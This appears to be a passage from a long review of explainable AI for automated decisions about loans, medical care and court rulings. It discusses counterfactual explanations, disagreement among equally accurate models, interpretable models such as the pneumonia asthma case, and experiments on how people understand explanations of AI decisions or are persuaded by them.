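All three results also assume that the intuition is correct, and often it isn't. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently for good legal reasons. Even a perfect model with a cut-off of 0.5 refuses someone at 0.49 and approves someone at 0.51. Counterfactual methods search for such pairs, so a very small counterfactual change is weak evidence of a mistake.

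### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three better kinds of evidence: disagreement among equally good models, wrong data, and relevant facts that the model ignored.

Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random seed. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but make different predictions about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. The two lenders that scored applicants at I + 2S and at 2I are a simple case, since they agreed about every existing applicant but disagreed about unusual ones. Past data can't show which lender is right. Freiesleben and colleagues count models as equally good only if the same selection process could have produced them, so the models must fit both the data and the developers' background knowledge.

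Suppose a lender trains ten such models, and for one applicant three approve and seven refuse. If the applicant's features warrant a refusal, three of the ten models are wrong. If they warrant an approval, seven are wrong. A lender that picks one of these models at random therefore has an estimated chance of at least 0.3 of deciding wrongly. In general:

chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)

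The theorem assumes that the recorded features are correct and that the lender's own model is a random draw from the same process. Ten models are also a small sample, so three approvals in ten could come from a process in which the true share is 10% or 60%.

The 0.3 is the chance that a randomly chosen model would have approved the applicant, not the chance that this refusal is wrong. If the applicant's features warrant a refusal, this refusal is right, and 0.3 is the chance that the lender would have picked a model that wrongly approved. A split of three to seven is a good reason for a person to look at the case again, but it doesn't show that the applicant should get the loan. Agreement among all ten models wouldn't prove much either, since they may share the same mistake.

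Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report the split among models to each applicant, and to draw those models at random and without regard to the applicant's features. Drawing them this way would stop a lender from choosing models because they agree.

Applicants have a much stronger case when the lender used wrong data, such as the clerk's typing error. If the lender's model approves the applicant with the corrected figure, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its model. To make this argument, applicants need to see the data on file and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

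The third kind of evidence consists of facts that the model didn't use. A student accused of cheating because of a detector's result may have handwritten notes and a version history of the essay. The accusation may have been reasonable given what the detector measured, but it isn't once the school has seen the drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They also offer a theorem that, if probabilities are estimated perfectly, using more features never leads to more normatively incorrect decisions on average.

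If we count mistakes, this holds in general only when the threshold is one half. Suppose a lender requires a chance of repayment above 80%, and 200 applicants each seem to have an 85% chance. The lender approves them all, and 30 default. If more evidence had shown that half of them had a 95% chance and the other half 75%, the lender would have refused the second half, 75 of whom would have repaid, and 5 of the first half would have defaulted. That makes 80 mistakes instead of 30. The lender would still be better off, because an 80% threshold implies that one default costs it as much as turning away four good customers. So more evidence helps the lender, but it may leave more good applicants without a loan.

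The theorem also assumes that the lender has the extra information about everyone, but applicants will submit only what helps them. The lender also has no model of how a student's notes or a borrower's insurance policy should change the probability. The applicant then has to do the explaining, and the outcome depends on negotiation.

These proposals would require decision-makers to train several models, risk exposing trade secrets and read whatever people send in. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an institution can't support challenges to its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate them. They add that European law arguably gives people a right to this evidence already.

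### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote require less of a useful explanation. They distinguish evidence that is enough to overturn a decision from evidence that is enough to trigger a review, and count a decision as contestable if people can get the second kind. This removes much of the apparent conflict with the theorems. The applicant who would have got 1,382 but not 1,344 can surely demand a review of the model, though not the loan itself.

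A counterfactual is most useful for challenging a decision when the problem is discrimination. Suppose the smallest change that would have got Kenji a job is one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the second counterfactual even though the first describes a smaller change. Disagreement among models wouldn't help him here, because if past hiring was biased, race may predict the recorded outcome and all the models may use it.

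Finding the right counterfactual can be laborious, however. A woman who was refused an interview might still be refused if only her race or only her gender were changed, but get one if both were. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

Counterfactuals are somewhat useful when a generally accurate model fails to fit a particular person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but it would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. He can learn from the counterfactual which pattern to dispute, but he needs a fair amount of medical knowledge to see that he can dispute it.

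Counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding errors in the data. If a bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for Aisha, a counterfactual reveals the error only if it happens to include that ratio. It is much easier to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

Because of these difficulties, Huang and Grote want people to test counterfactuals of their own. Behm could then have asked separately about his personality test and his race, whereas an employer might have told him only that he would have got the job if he had had a doctorate. Repeated querying also lets people use what they know about their own lives.

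The number of queries has to be limited to protect private information and the model, so people have to decide whether to test their most plausible suspicion first or spread their queries over different kinds of feature. They may not know where to start. Behm, for example, may not have realised that his illness was relevant to the test. Huang and Grote take up Vredenburgh's suggestion that case workers help people choose their questions, much as a doctor asks a patient about things the patient hadn't thought to mention.

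Case workers cost money, and people who learn how a model works can game it, which tends to favour those who are already well off. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable. Institutions could reduce the cost by showing people their recorded data first, which is cheap and leaves the queries for questions that the record can't answer.

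## The view that testing or simpler models should take the place of explanation

Case workers, extra models and limited queries all cost money, and sceptics of explanation think institutions should spend it on reducing mistakes instead. Some want opaque models tested in trials like those for new medicines, and would not require explanations for models that pass. Others would replace opaque models with interpretable ones wherever the stakes are high.

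### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. They relied on evidence that patients got better.

Plausible explanations have sometimes led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong.

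Defenders of testing conclude that a trial is better evidence than an explanation where causal knowledge is incomplete, as it often is in medicine. They would approve a model for one stated use, as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, after comparing it with current practice on several populations. They argue that patients would die if a hospital chose an interpretable model that missed more tumours. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against the charge that preferring such models is a "lethal prejudice".

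Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. A doctor who sees a highlighted area on a scan can't tell whether the model used it for a good reason, and has to rely on intuition. Ghassemi still considers explanations useful for auditing systems for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of one of her talks.

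### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On a measure of how well a model ranks patients who died above survivors, where guessing scores 0.5, a neural network scored 0.86 on one dataset. Logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score from the patient's features, scored 0.77.

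The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

The researchers asked the project's doctors about the pattern. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger for pneumonia patients, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and these patients probably also sought help sooner because they paid attention to their breathing. They got such good care that they died less often than other patients.

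Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, but 20% would die if sent home. A model trained on hospital records correctly predicts 5% for patients treated in the usual way. A hospital deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the 20%, which is the result of an intervention (sending the patient home) and isn't in the records. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that the pattern would be right for an insurer estimating its costs and wrong for a hospital choosing whom to admit.

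The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they abandoned the network because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with it. Perhaps pregnant women also got especially intensive care, in which case the network might recommend sending them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix this by changing one weight.

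Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a model of this form:

log-odds of death = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each f is a curve or surface that the computer learns from the data. A doctor can see from the graph for age how much being 80 adds to the risk. The second sum covers ten pairs of features, such as age and cancer. This model scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and than random forests (0.846), an opaque method that combines many decision trees.

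It also linked asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk. Nobody had noticed the last two links in the 1990s. The graph for heart rate showed that no patients had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because normal rates were coded as zero.

The model didn't show why asthma was associated with lower risk. The doctors could explain the pattern because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatic patients. Caruana and colleagues only suspect a similar reason for the patterns in lung disease and chest pain. The graph for age has a small jump at 67, which might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, or might be an accident of the data. Caruana and colleagues warn that people are tempted to interpret readable graphs causally, even though a graph can change when someone adds or removes other features.

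Reading the model also doesn't show how to repair it. Caruana says that deleting asthma from the data doesn't work, presumably because the model then learns the same pattern from related features such as wheezing. It is better to keep asthma in the data during training and edit its graph afterwards, but somebody has to decide what the new graph should look like. Setting the asthma term to zero makes the model ignore asthma, which still understates the risk if asthmatic patients are in more danger than others.

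### Whether a trial would have caught it

Defenders of testing can reply that the network was good at predicting deaths under existing care, and that the mistake was planning to use it to decide who went home. Testing it on more hospital records wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because those records contain the same pattern. A trial in which the network made those decisions would have tested the planned use, but asthmatic patients might have died before anyone noticed the problem.

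Even that trial might have missed the harm to asthmatic patients. Suppose the network makes decisions for 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have asthma. Sending the asthmatic patients home raises their death rate from 5% to 20%, which is 75 extra deaths. If its decisions for the other 9,500 patients lower their death rate by one percentage point, that prevents 95 deaths. The trial then shows 20 fewer deaths overall, and the network passes. The researchers would discover the harm only by looking at asthmatic patients separately, which the readable rule gave them a reason to do.

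Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between testing and explanation a false dichotomy. They say explanations can help developers reject implausible models before a trial and decide which patient characteristics to balance between trial groups. Trials are slow and expensive, and often recruit patients who differ from those in ordinary practice. Cinà and colleagues also question the comparison with drugs, since hospitals allow only specialists to operate radiography machines. They think this is because safe use requires some understanding of how the machines can fail.

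That comparison has its own weakness, because a radiographer's training rests on well-established physics, whereas a doctor with a list of feature scores has something much less dependable. But *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* claims more specifically that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, which researchers can check with a trial. Cinà and colleagues don't want explanations to replace testing, and they accept that an explanation reveals causes in the world only if the model itself is causal.

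### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that every explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. This is a good argument against a simplified copy of a whole model, but a statement about one decision, such as "With savings of 25, we would have approved you", can be exactly true without reproducing the lender's model.

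Rudin's more important claim is that when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or income, readable models are usually as accurate as complex ones, or nearly so. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved its predictions much more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and trying again.

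Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, the American program for predicting reoffending, which uses more than 130 factors. A method called CORELS produced a much shorter model, which predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if they are:

- a man aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules made both kinds of error about as often as COMPAS did. CORELS finds such a list by minimising

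share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

Short models are also less prone to typing errors. Rudin notes that if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain a mistake. With 130 independent entries, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, compared with about 3% for three entries. It is also easier to see what a short model leaves out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

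A 19-year-old man with no criminal record can read the three rules and see that they predict his arrest because of his age and sex, but that doesn't justify treating him on that basis. The rules match COMPAS in accuracy, but both may still be too inaccurate to justify keeping anyone in jail. Rudin also says that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it, so the example is stronger evidence against secrecy than against complex machine learning.

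Some "readable" models are too large for anyone to take in at once. Caruana and colleagues built a model with 3,956 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was practically as accurate as the best opaque model they tried, but it had over 4,000 terms, so they showed the six that added most to a particular patient's risk. This resembles feature attribution, but the numbers are actual parts of the model and the full set adds up to its prediction.

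Rudin suggests two laws. One would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. The other, weaker law would make organisations report how accurate readable alternatives are. It seems easy to justify, though a firm could make a half-hearted attempt at a readable model and report that it failed. Regulators could guard against this by letting outsiders try to build one with the same data.

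*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes systematically searching the Rashomon set, which is all the models that are about equally accurate, for ones that are also readable and ethically acceptable. But a readable model isn't necessarily the right one. The lenders that scored applicants at I + 2S and at 2I both had readable formulas, yet they would give a refused customer different reasons.

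Leonelli (2026) objects in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that institutions increasingly depend on large language models, and that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". For a benefits claim, Leonelli would have a language model extract facts such as employment and residency from the documents. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities, would then draw the conclusion from those facts. The claimant could challenge a particular fact or link.

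Leonelli admits that nobody has found a reliable way to translate text into the network's variables. If the language model misreads a letter, the decision may still be wrong, but the misreading will be on record where the claimant can find it. This design keeps much of Rudin's idea, because a readable model still reaches the conclusion. A lender whose data are already in a table doesn't need a language model to score them.

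### Whether officials meet the same standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. A loan officer may form a view within seconds because an applicant is well dressed, then later give a more respectable reason and believe it. Officials justify their decisions in a few sentences. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they think ordinary practical reasons should satisfy it. They also think that insisting on seeing the machine's inner workings could keep useful tools out of hospitals and courts.

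Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and deny that people have a right to an explanation in most cases. They think explanations are often unnecessary or impossible to provide, and that there are often better ways to get the benefits people want from them. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science.

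Hill replies in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if people and machines are equally opaque, they are opaque in different ways. Human reasoning is fairly stable and similar from person to person, so we know roughly what can go wrong with it. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, and they may discriminate in ways that nobody recognises. *Algorithmic and human decision making*, by Günther and Kasirzadeh, also defends a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

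Hill exaggerates how uniform people are, since two loan officers can easily disagree about the same applicant. But that disagreement gives an applicant refused at one branch some chance of approval at another. If a bank uses one model in every branch, they will all make the same mistake.

A double standard for people and machines also has a practical justification. A lender can rerun its program with one input changed as often as it likes, but nobody can make a loan officer forget an applicant and judge the same person again with a different accent. It is reasonable to require more information about a machine's decisions where that information is easy to get. This justifies demanding answers about which inputs changed a decision, but not a full account of a network's inner workings.

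### What a track record offers one person

Suppose a lender refuses 200 applicants, and 30 of those refusals are mistakes. A refused applicant who knows this can work out that there is a 15% chance their refusal was a mistake, but the other 199 would get the same figure.

Huang and Grote point out that developers and institutions bear the burden of proving that a model is reliable overall, but the person affected by a particular decision has to find the error in it. The model's track record does not help them find it.

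The lender probably doesn't know the 15% figure either. It sees whether approved applicants repay, but not whether refused applicants would have repaid, just as the hospital records didn't show what would have happened to asthmatic patients at home. The lender could find out by approving a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, at the cost of some extra defaults. Without a test like this, its track record provides the least information about refused applicants, who are the most likely to complain.

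Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a general right to explanation. Even rare cases add up, though, when institutions make millions of decisions. If one decision in every 1,000 is such a case, ten million decisions produce 10,000 of them, and the people affected don't know it. Still, Karlan and Kugelberg's argument is a reason to give detailed explanations only to people who appeal.

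Other sceptics would judge automated systems by their outcomes. If a lender's decisions consistently favour the rich, regulators can act without knowing how the model works. This may protect groups, but it does little for someone whose case is too unusual to show up in statistics.

A more promising alternative is a fresh hearing, in which an official reviews the applicant's documents and decides again. This would correct a typing error without any explanation of the model. But applicants need to know what evidence to bring. Someone who assumes the lender doubted their job security will bring an employment contract, when the problem was their savings.

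*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, and that using an automated system sometimes violates this duty. For example, an official at a hearing can fail to give an applicant proper consideration if the official sees an opaque score alongside the applicant's documents. The official may mark the applicant down for low savings without knowing that those savings have already lowered the score.

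## What users and affected people ask for and what they understand

An explanation can satisfy any of these views and still fail because the recipient misreads it. Researchers have seldom checked whether this happens. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21% included any test with users.

### How people explain things to each other

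Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller thinks most AI researchers rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and draws four findings from the survey that they tend to overlook:

- People ask why one thing happened instead of another.
- They rarely expect a complete list of causes. They pick out one or two, and various biases affect the choice.
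- Causes satisfy them more than probabilities do. A statistical pattern is a poor explanation unless it comes with a reason for the pattern.
- They explain things in conversation, and adjust what they say to what they think the other person believes.

The answer to a "why" question often depends on which alternative the person has in mind. In Miller's example, a program labels a picture as a spider. If someone asks why it isn't a beetle, the answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If they ask why it isn't an octopus, the number of legs doesn't explain the label, since an octopus can also have eight. The answer is then that the program only classifies arthropods.

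A loan applicant might ask, "Why did you refuse me this year when you approved me last year?" The answer may be that the lender raised its pass mark from 60 to 80. The applicant's income and savings haven't changed, so a list of feature scores wouldn't contain this answer.

The finding about probabilities creates a problem for lenders. A lender may know only that people with low savings default more often. Customers who hear this will want to know why, and the lender would have to investigate or guess. A guess about job loss would probably satisfy them even if it were false.

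Miller also distinguishes finding the causes of an event from explaining it, which means selecting some of those causes and communicating them. Even a causal account that is "accurate and complete" in Karimi's sense therefore provides only possible answers, from which someone must still select an explanation.

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, list three grounds for choosing what to include in an explanation: what the recipient considers relevant, what is unusual, and what somebody could change. These can favour different causes of the same refusal. An applicant's income may be unusually low while their savings are easier to change, and the applicant may think only their record of never missing a rent payment is relevant.

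Lai and colleagues tested selection by relevance in two experiments, with 118 and 161 participants. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI, and saw which words had influenced its prediction. Giving priority to words that people considered relevant improved participants' decisions and their sense of understanding the model. This method suits someone judging a review but would be risky for a refused applicant, because the cause they most need to hear about may be one nobody would expect, such as their postcode.

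Some people want more than one or two causes. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants who liked complete explanations thought they gave a good overview, while those who liked contrastive and counterfactual ones valued their brevity. A conversation can serve both groups by starting with a short answer and adding detail on request. Participants also favoured explanations that fitted their existing beliefs, so their preferences are a poor guide to which explanations are true.

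### What different people ask

Researchers often classify users' questions with a "question bank" that Liao and colleagues published in 2020. It includes questions about why the system made a decision, how the system works in general, what would happen if an input changed, and how to get a different result. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) applies the question bank to loan approvals.

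Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, use four questions for credit decisions:

- Which factors had the biggest impact on the score?
- Did a particular factor help or hurt?
- Would increasing that factor raise or lower the score?
- What could the applicant change to reach a certain score?

The researchers chose these questions, so the questions don't show what applicants ask unprompted. None of them is about whether the system treats applicants fairly, though Mittelstadt and colleagues expect decision subjects to ask that.

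People subject to AI decisions differ in which changes they find easy to make. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a two-day study in which 41 participants faced realistic credit applications. The results supported estimating how hard each change is for each person instead of using one measure of distance for everyone. For example, one applicant may find it easier to get money from a relative than to get a raise, while another may find the raise easier.

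Knowing which changes would be pointless can also help people. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested statements that begin with "even if". In one scenario, a bank tells a customer that it would have refused her even if she had asked for $1,397 instead of $14,318. Participants preferred statements that also gave a reason, in this case that she was 57. The longer statement saves her from a useless second application. It also gives her grounds to complain that her age counted against her, so banks may find it less appealing than customers do.

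Data protection specialists may want still more. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) used questionnaires and follow-up interviews to find out what experts expect of explanations under the European rules. The experts' concerns included whether the information was complete and would help people exercise their rights.

People who work with AI systems have other questions. Clinicians may want both the reasons for an individual prediction and general information about the model's behaviour, according to research that Xuan and colleagues review. Mittelstadt and colleagues expect developers to ask whether the system works as intended, makes decisions that seem sensible, and complies with equality law. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023), Mei, Saxon and colleagues conclude from a literature survey that practitioners often need to debug models or reproduce results, while users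 tend to want only a basic overview and can be overloaded by too much detail.

Experts don't always use explanations correctly. Xuan and colleagues cite one study that found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists, and another in which practitioners' expectations of feature scores didn't consistently match the methods' assumptions.

### What people read into an explanation

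Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had applied for credit cards but had no training in machine learning. Each participant saw three explanations of the same AI credit score: SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change as each input varied. They had to answer four questions using each explanation alone. No single explanation could answer all four, but participants rarely noticed this.

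Four of the nine used a factor's SHAP score to infer how changing it would affect the result, assuming, for example, that a factor with a negative score needed to go up. Seven thought the factors in the counterfactual must be the most important. In the loan example, they would conclude from "savings of 25" that savings mattered most, although income and savings each lowered the score by 20 points. All nine judged importance from the steepness or shape of the curves, which don't show importance.

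Seeing all three explanations side by side didn't reliably correct these mistakes. Participants tended to pick a favourite and use it for everything. One participant couldn't understand the SHAP scores and ignored them.

The researchers then ran an online experiment with 316 people, each of whom answered ten questions about either SHAP scores or the curves. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw only the SHAP scores got 49% of all ten questions right and 68% of the four answerable ones, which works out at about 37% of the other six.

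Other participants practised with a chatbot before taking the test without it. One version of the chatbot only pointed out what the explanation couldn't show, and the other also supplied an explanation that could answer the question.

| Preparation | Correct answers, SHAP scores | Correct answers, curves |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% | 40% |
| Chatbot that pointed out limits | 61% | 49% |
| Chatbot that also supplied another explanation | 76% | 72% |

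The fuller chatbot also improved participants' answers to the answerable questions. Choosing "cannot tell" more often, as people may do when they have just heard about an explanation's limits, wouldn't produce that improvement. It is more doubtful that customers would use the chatbot, since participants had to ask it at least ten questions before the test.

People can also mistake what causes a model's prediction for what causes the outcome in the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked participants to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An AI predicted that he earned less than £30,000. Some participants also read counterfactuals, for example that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

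In the first experiment, with 93 participants, people who read the counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than people who saw only the prediction. They didn't think the factors predicted salary any better, so the counterfactuals seem to have changed their beliefs about causes specifically. The effect was fairly small. It appeared again in a second experiment with 271 participants, but a note explaining that the AI learns correlations, which may not be causes, reduced the recommendations to about the same level as among people who had read no counterfactuals. A lender could add such a note to its letters at almost no cost.

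### Feeling informed and predicting correctly

One way to test whether people understand a system is to ask them to predict its next decision. Warren and colleagues did this with 127 people and a simulated app that judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving. The app used each drinker's weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether they had eaten.

Participants first predicted the app's decision in 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each one. One group also read a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group read a causal explanation, such as that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

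| Explanation | Correct predictions over both rounds | Satisfaction, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 |

The counterfactual group made significantly more correct predictions than the control group, but the difference was only about two in 40. The causal group's accuracy didn't differ significantly from either other group's. Yet people were clearly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones.

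A "causal explanation" in this experiment was one sentence that named one cause, so the result isn't evidence against the much fuller causal accounts Karimi wants. The counterfactual sentence also contained more information, because it gave a number of units that would have been low enough.

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) made the counterfactual and causal explanations more alike by using words like "more" and "few" instead of exact numbers. In their first experiment, 177 people read 16 explained decisions and then predicted 16 new ones. Some used the alcohol app, and others used an app with the same logic that judged whether unfamiliar chemicals were safe to handle.

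People rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful, but they predicted equally well with either kind. They were right 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% about chemicals, where guessing would get 50%. This is discouraging for loan applicants, who may know little about credit scoring and usually get one explanation, not 16.

In the second experiment, 173 other people said whether they themselves would drive, or handle the chemical, given the stated facts. This time the counterfactual group was slightly more accurate than the causal group overall, but it was about 15 percentage points more accurate when the right answer was yes and about 8 points less accurate when it was no. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation influences people more when it mentions the bad outcome, as counterfactuals do when the real outcome was good. But the same pattern would appear if counterfactuals just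 made people more likely to say yes. That would matter because wrongly deciding to drive is much worse than wrongly taking a taxi.

In two further experiments, the apps got every decision wrong. People found the explanations less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, presumably because they could tell that the alcohol app was wrong. Celar and Byrne mention finance as an area where people may have few prior beliefs, so a customer may find a bad explanation of a bad credit decision reasonable.

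Explanations sometimes improve people's predictions more than their sense of being informed. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites a study by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions without reliably making them more confident.

Counterfactuals helped much more in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), an online game study. Players tried to make a pack of aliens grow by choosing how many leaves of five plants to feed it. Only three of the plants mattered. After every two rounds, players saw a summary of their choices, and about half also saw counterfactuals, which were choices that would have worked better. The researchers analysed 39 players. Those who saw counterfactuals improved over the 12 rounds, while none of the others had got their pack above the minimum size by the end.

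In a simpler version with 43 players, where two plants mattered, the counterfactual group again grew larger packs. But they were no better than the others at naming the plants that mattered, so playing well didn't require much explicit understanding.

The counterfactuals probably helped more here because they showed players a better move, whereas in the driving experiments they gave only a clue about other people's cases. A refused applicant who wants to know how to get the loan is in much the same position as the players. A single counterfactual is less helpful to an applicant who wants to know whether the lender treats other people differently, because that requires predicting decisions about those people.

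*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) found that people in an abstract setting learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. This result may not apply to lending, where an applicant can't act on an implausible change.

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared feature weights with if-then rules in an experiment with 340 participants. People had to predict an AI's decisions about wine or mushrooms, and to change one attribute so that the decision flipped. Weights helped most with wine, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were not linear. People were worse at flipping decisions than at predicting them, which supports the case for directly telling refused applicants a change that would be enough to reverse the decision.

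### What each party needs

Most participants in these experiments were volunteers with nothing at stake, and the experiments didn't test loan officers or judges at work. The evidence is therefore strongest for decision subjects. The needs the table lists for regulators and courts follow mainly from their tasks.

| Party | Main questions | What the causal account should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Decision subject | Why did you refuse me instead of approving me? What can I change? Was this fair? | The recorded inputs, one or two model-level causes, a change within reach, and a note on what the explanation doesn't show |
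| Operator, such as a loan officer or clinician | Should I rely on this output for this person? | The model-level causes in this case, and the kinds of case in which the model tends to fail |
| Developer | Is the system working as intended? | The effects of interventions on inputs and internal states, across many cases |
| Regulator | Does the system disadvantage some group? | The effects of protected characteristics and related inputs, across all decisions |
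| Court | Did this error lead to this refusal? | The actual cause of one decision, and what would have happened without the error |

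## Whether explanations inform people or merely persuade them

An explanation is useless if nobody believes it. An applicant who doesn't believe that savings count double won't bother to save more or to check the savings figure on file. But people also believe false explanations. A lender can easily persuade applicants with an explanation that doesn't match how its model works, and they may accept a wrong decision as a result. The organisers of the workshop at Imperial College London looked to causality to keep explanations faithful to the model, and to persuasion to make them work for users.

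### Persuading people of something true

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as communication intended to change people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour without coercing them. By that definition, a doctor who talks a frightened patient through a scan is persuading, and few people would object. Similarly, a lender can reasonably use plain words and a familiar example to explain a decision, as long as the explanation is true.

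Marusich and colleagues describe a study in which Martens and colleagues used language models to turn SHAP scores and counterfactual explanations into short narratives. General users found the narratives more convincing than the originals in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactuals. The SHAP narratives also greatly improved users' understanding of the model's reasoning. They didn't change how often users agreed with the AI's decisions, which makes this the most defensible kind of persuasion.

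The organization that writes an explanation usually gains when readers accept the decision. A lender, for example, saves staff time when rejected applicants don't complain. Requiring every statement to be true only partly protects applicants, since the lender can choose which true statements to include. A convincing explanation may also remove the doubt that would have led someone to check their file.

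Persuasion seems acceptable if the explanation is faithful and people can still recognise a wrong decision after reading it. Researchers can test the second condition.

### Losing a case in an AI-assisted court

In November 2026, University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced a study of how people react to losing in court. The researchers asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine an unfavourable ruling that a court had reached with help from AI. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

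According to ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, explanations raised people's confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with a general explanation and 4.33 with one about the recommendation.

The drop in intended appeals from a general description of the AI system was about 86% as large as the drop from the more specific explanation. This is surprising because a general description contains little about the reader's own case, so it gives them little help in judging whether the court got that case wrong.

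The researchers think explanations work largely by making people feel respected, a feeling that accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This result is hard to interpret causally, because people who already trust a process may also say that it respects them. But the researchers' view fits an experiment by Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023), in which people who had experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest the ruling. The effect on trust was weaker among people who blamed outside causes for the outcome of their case.

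Courts should always treat people with respect. But a respectful court can still reach the wrong result, and then the loser should appeal.

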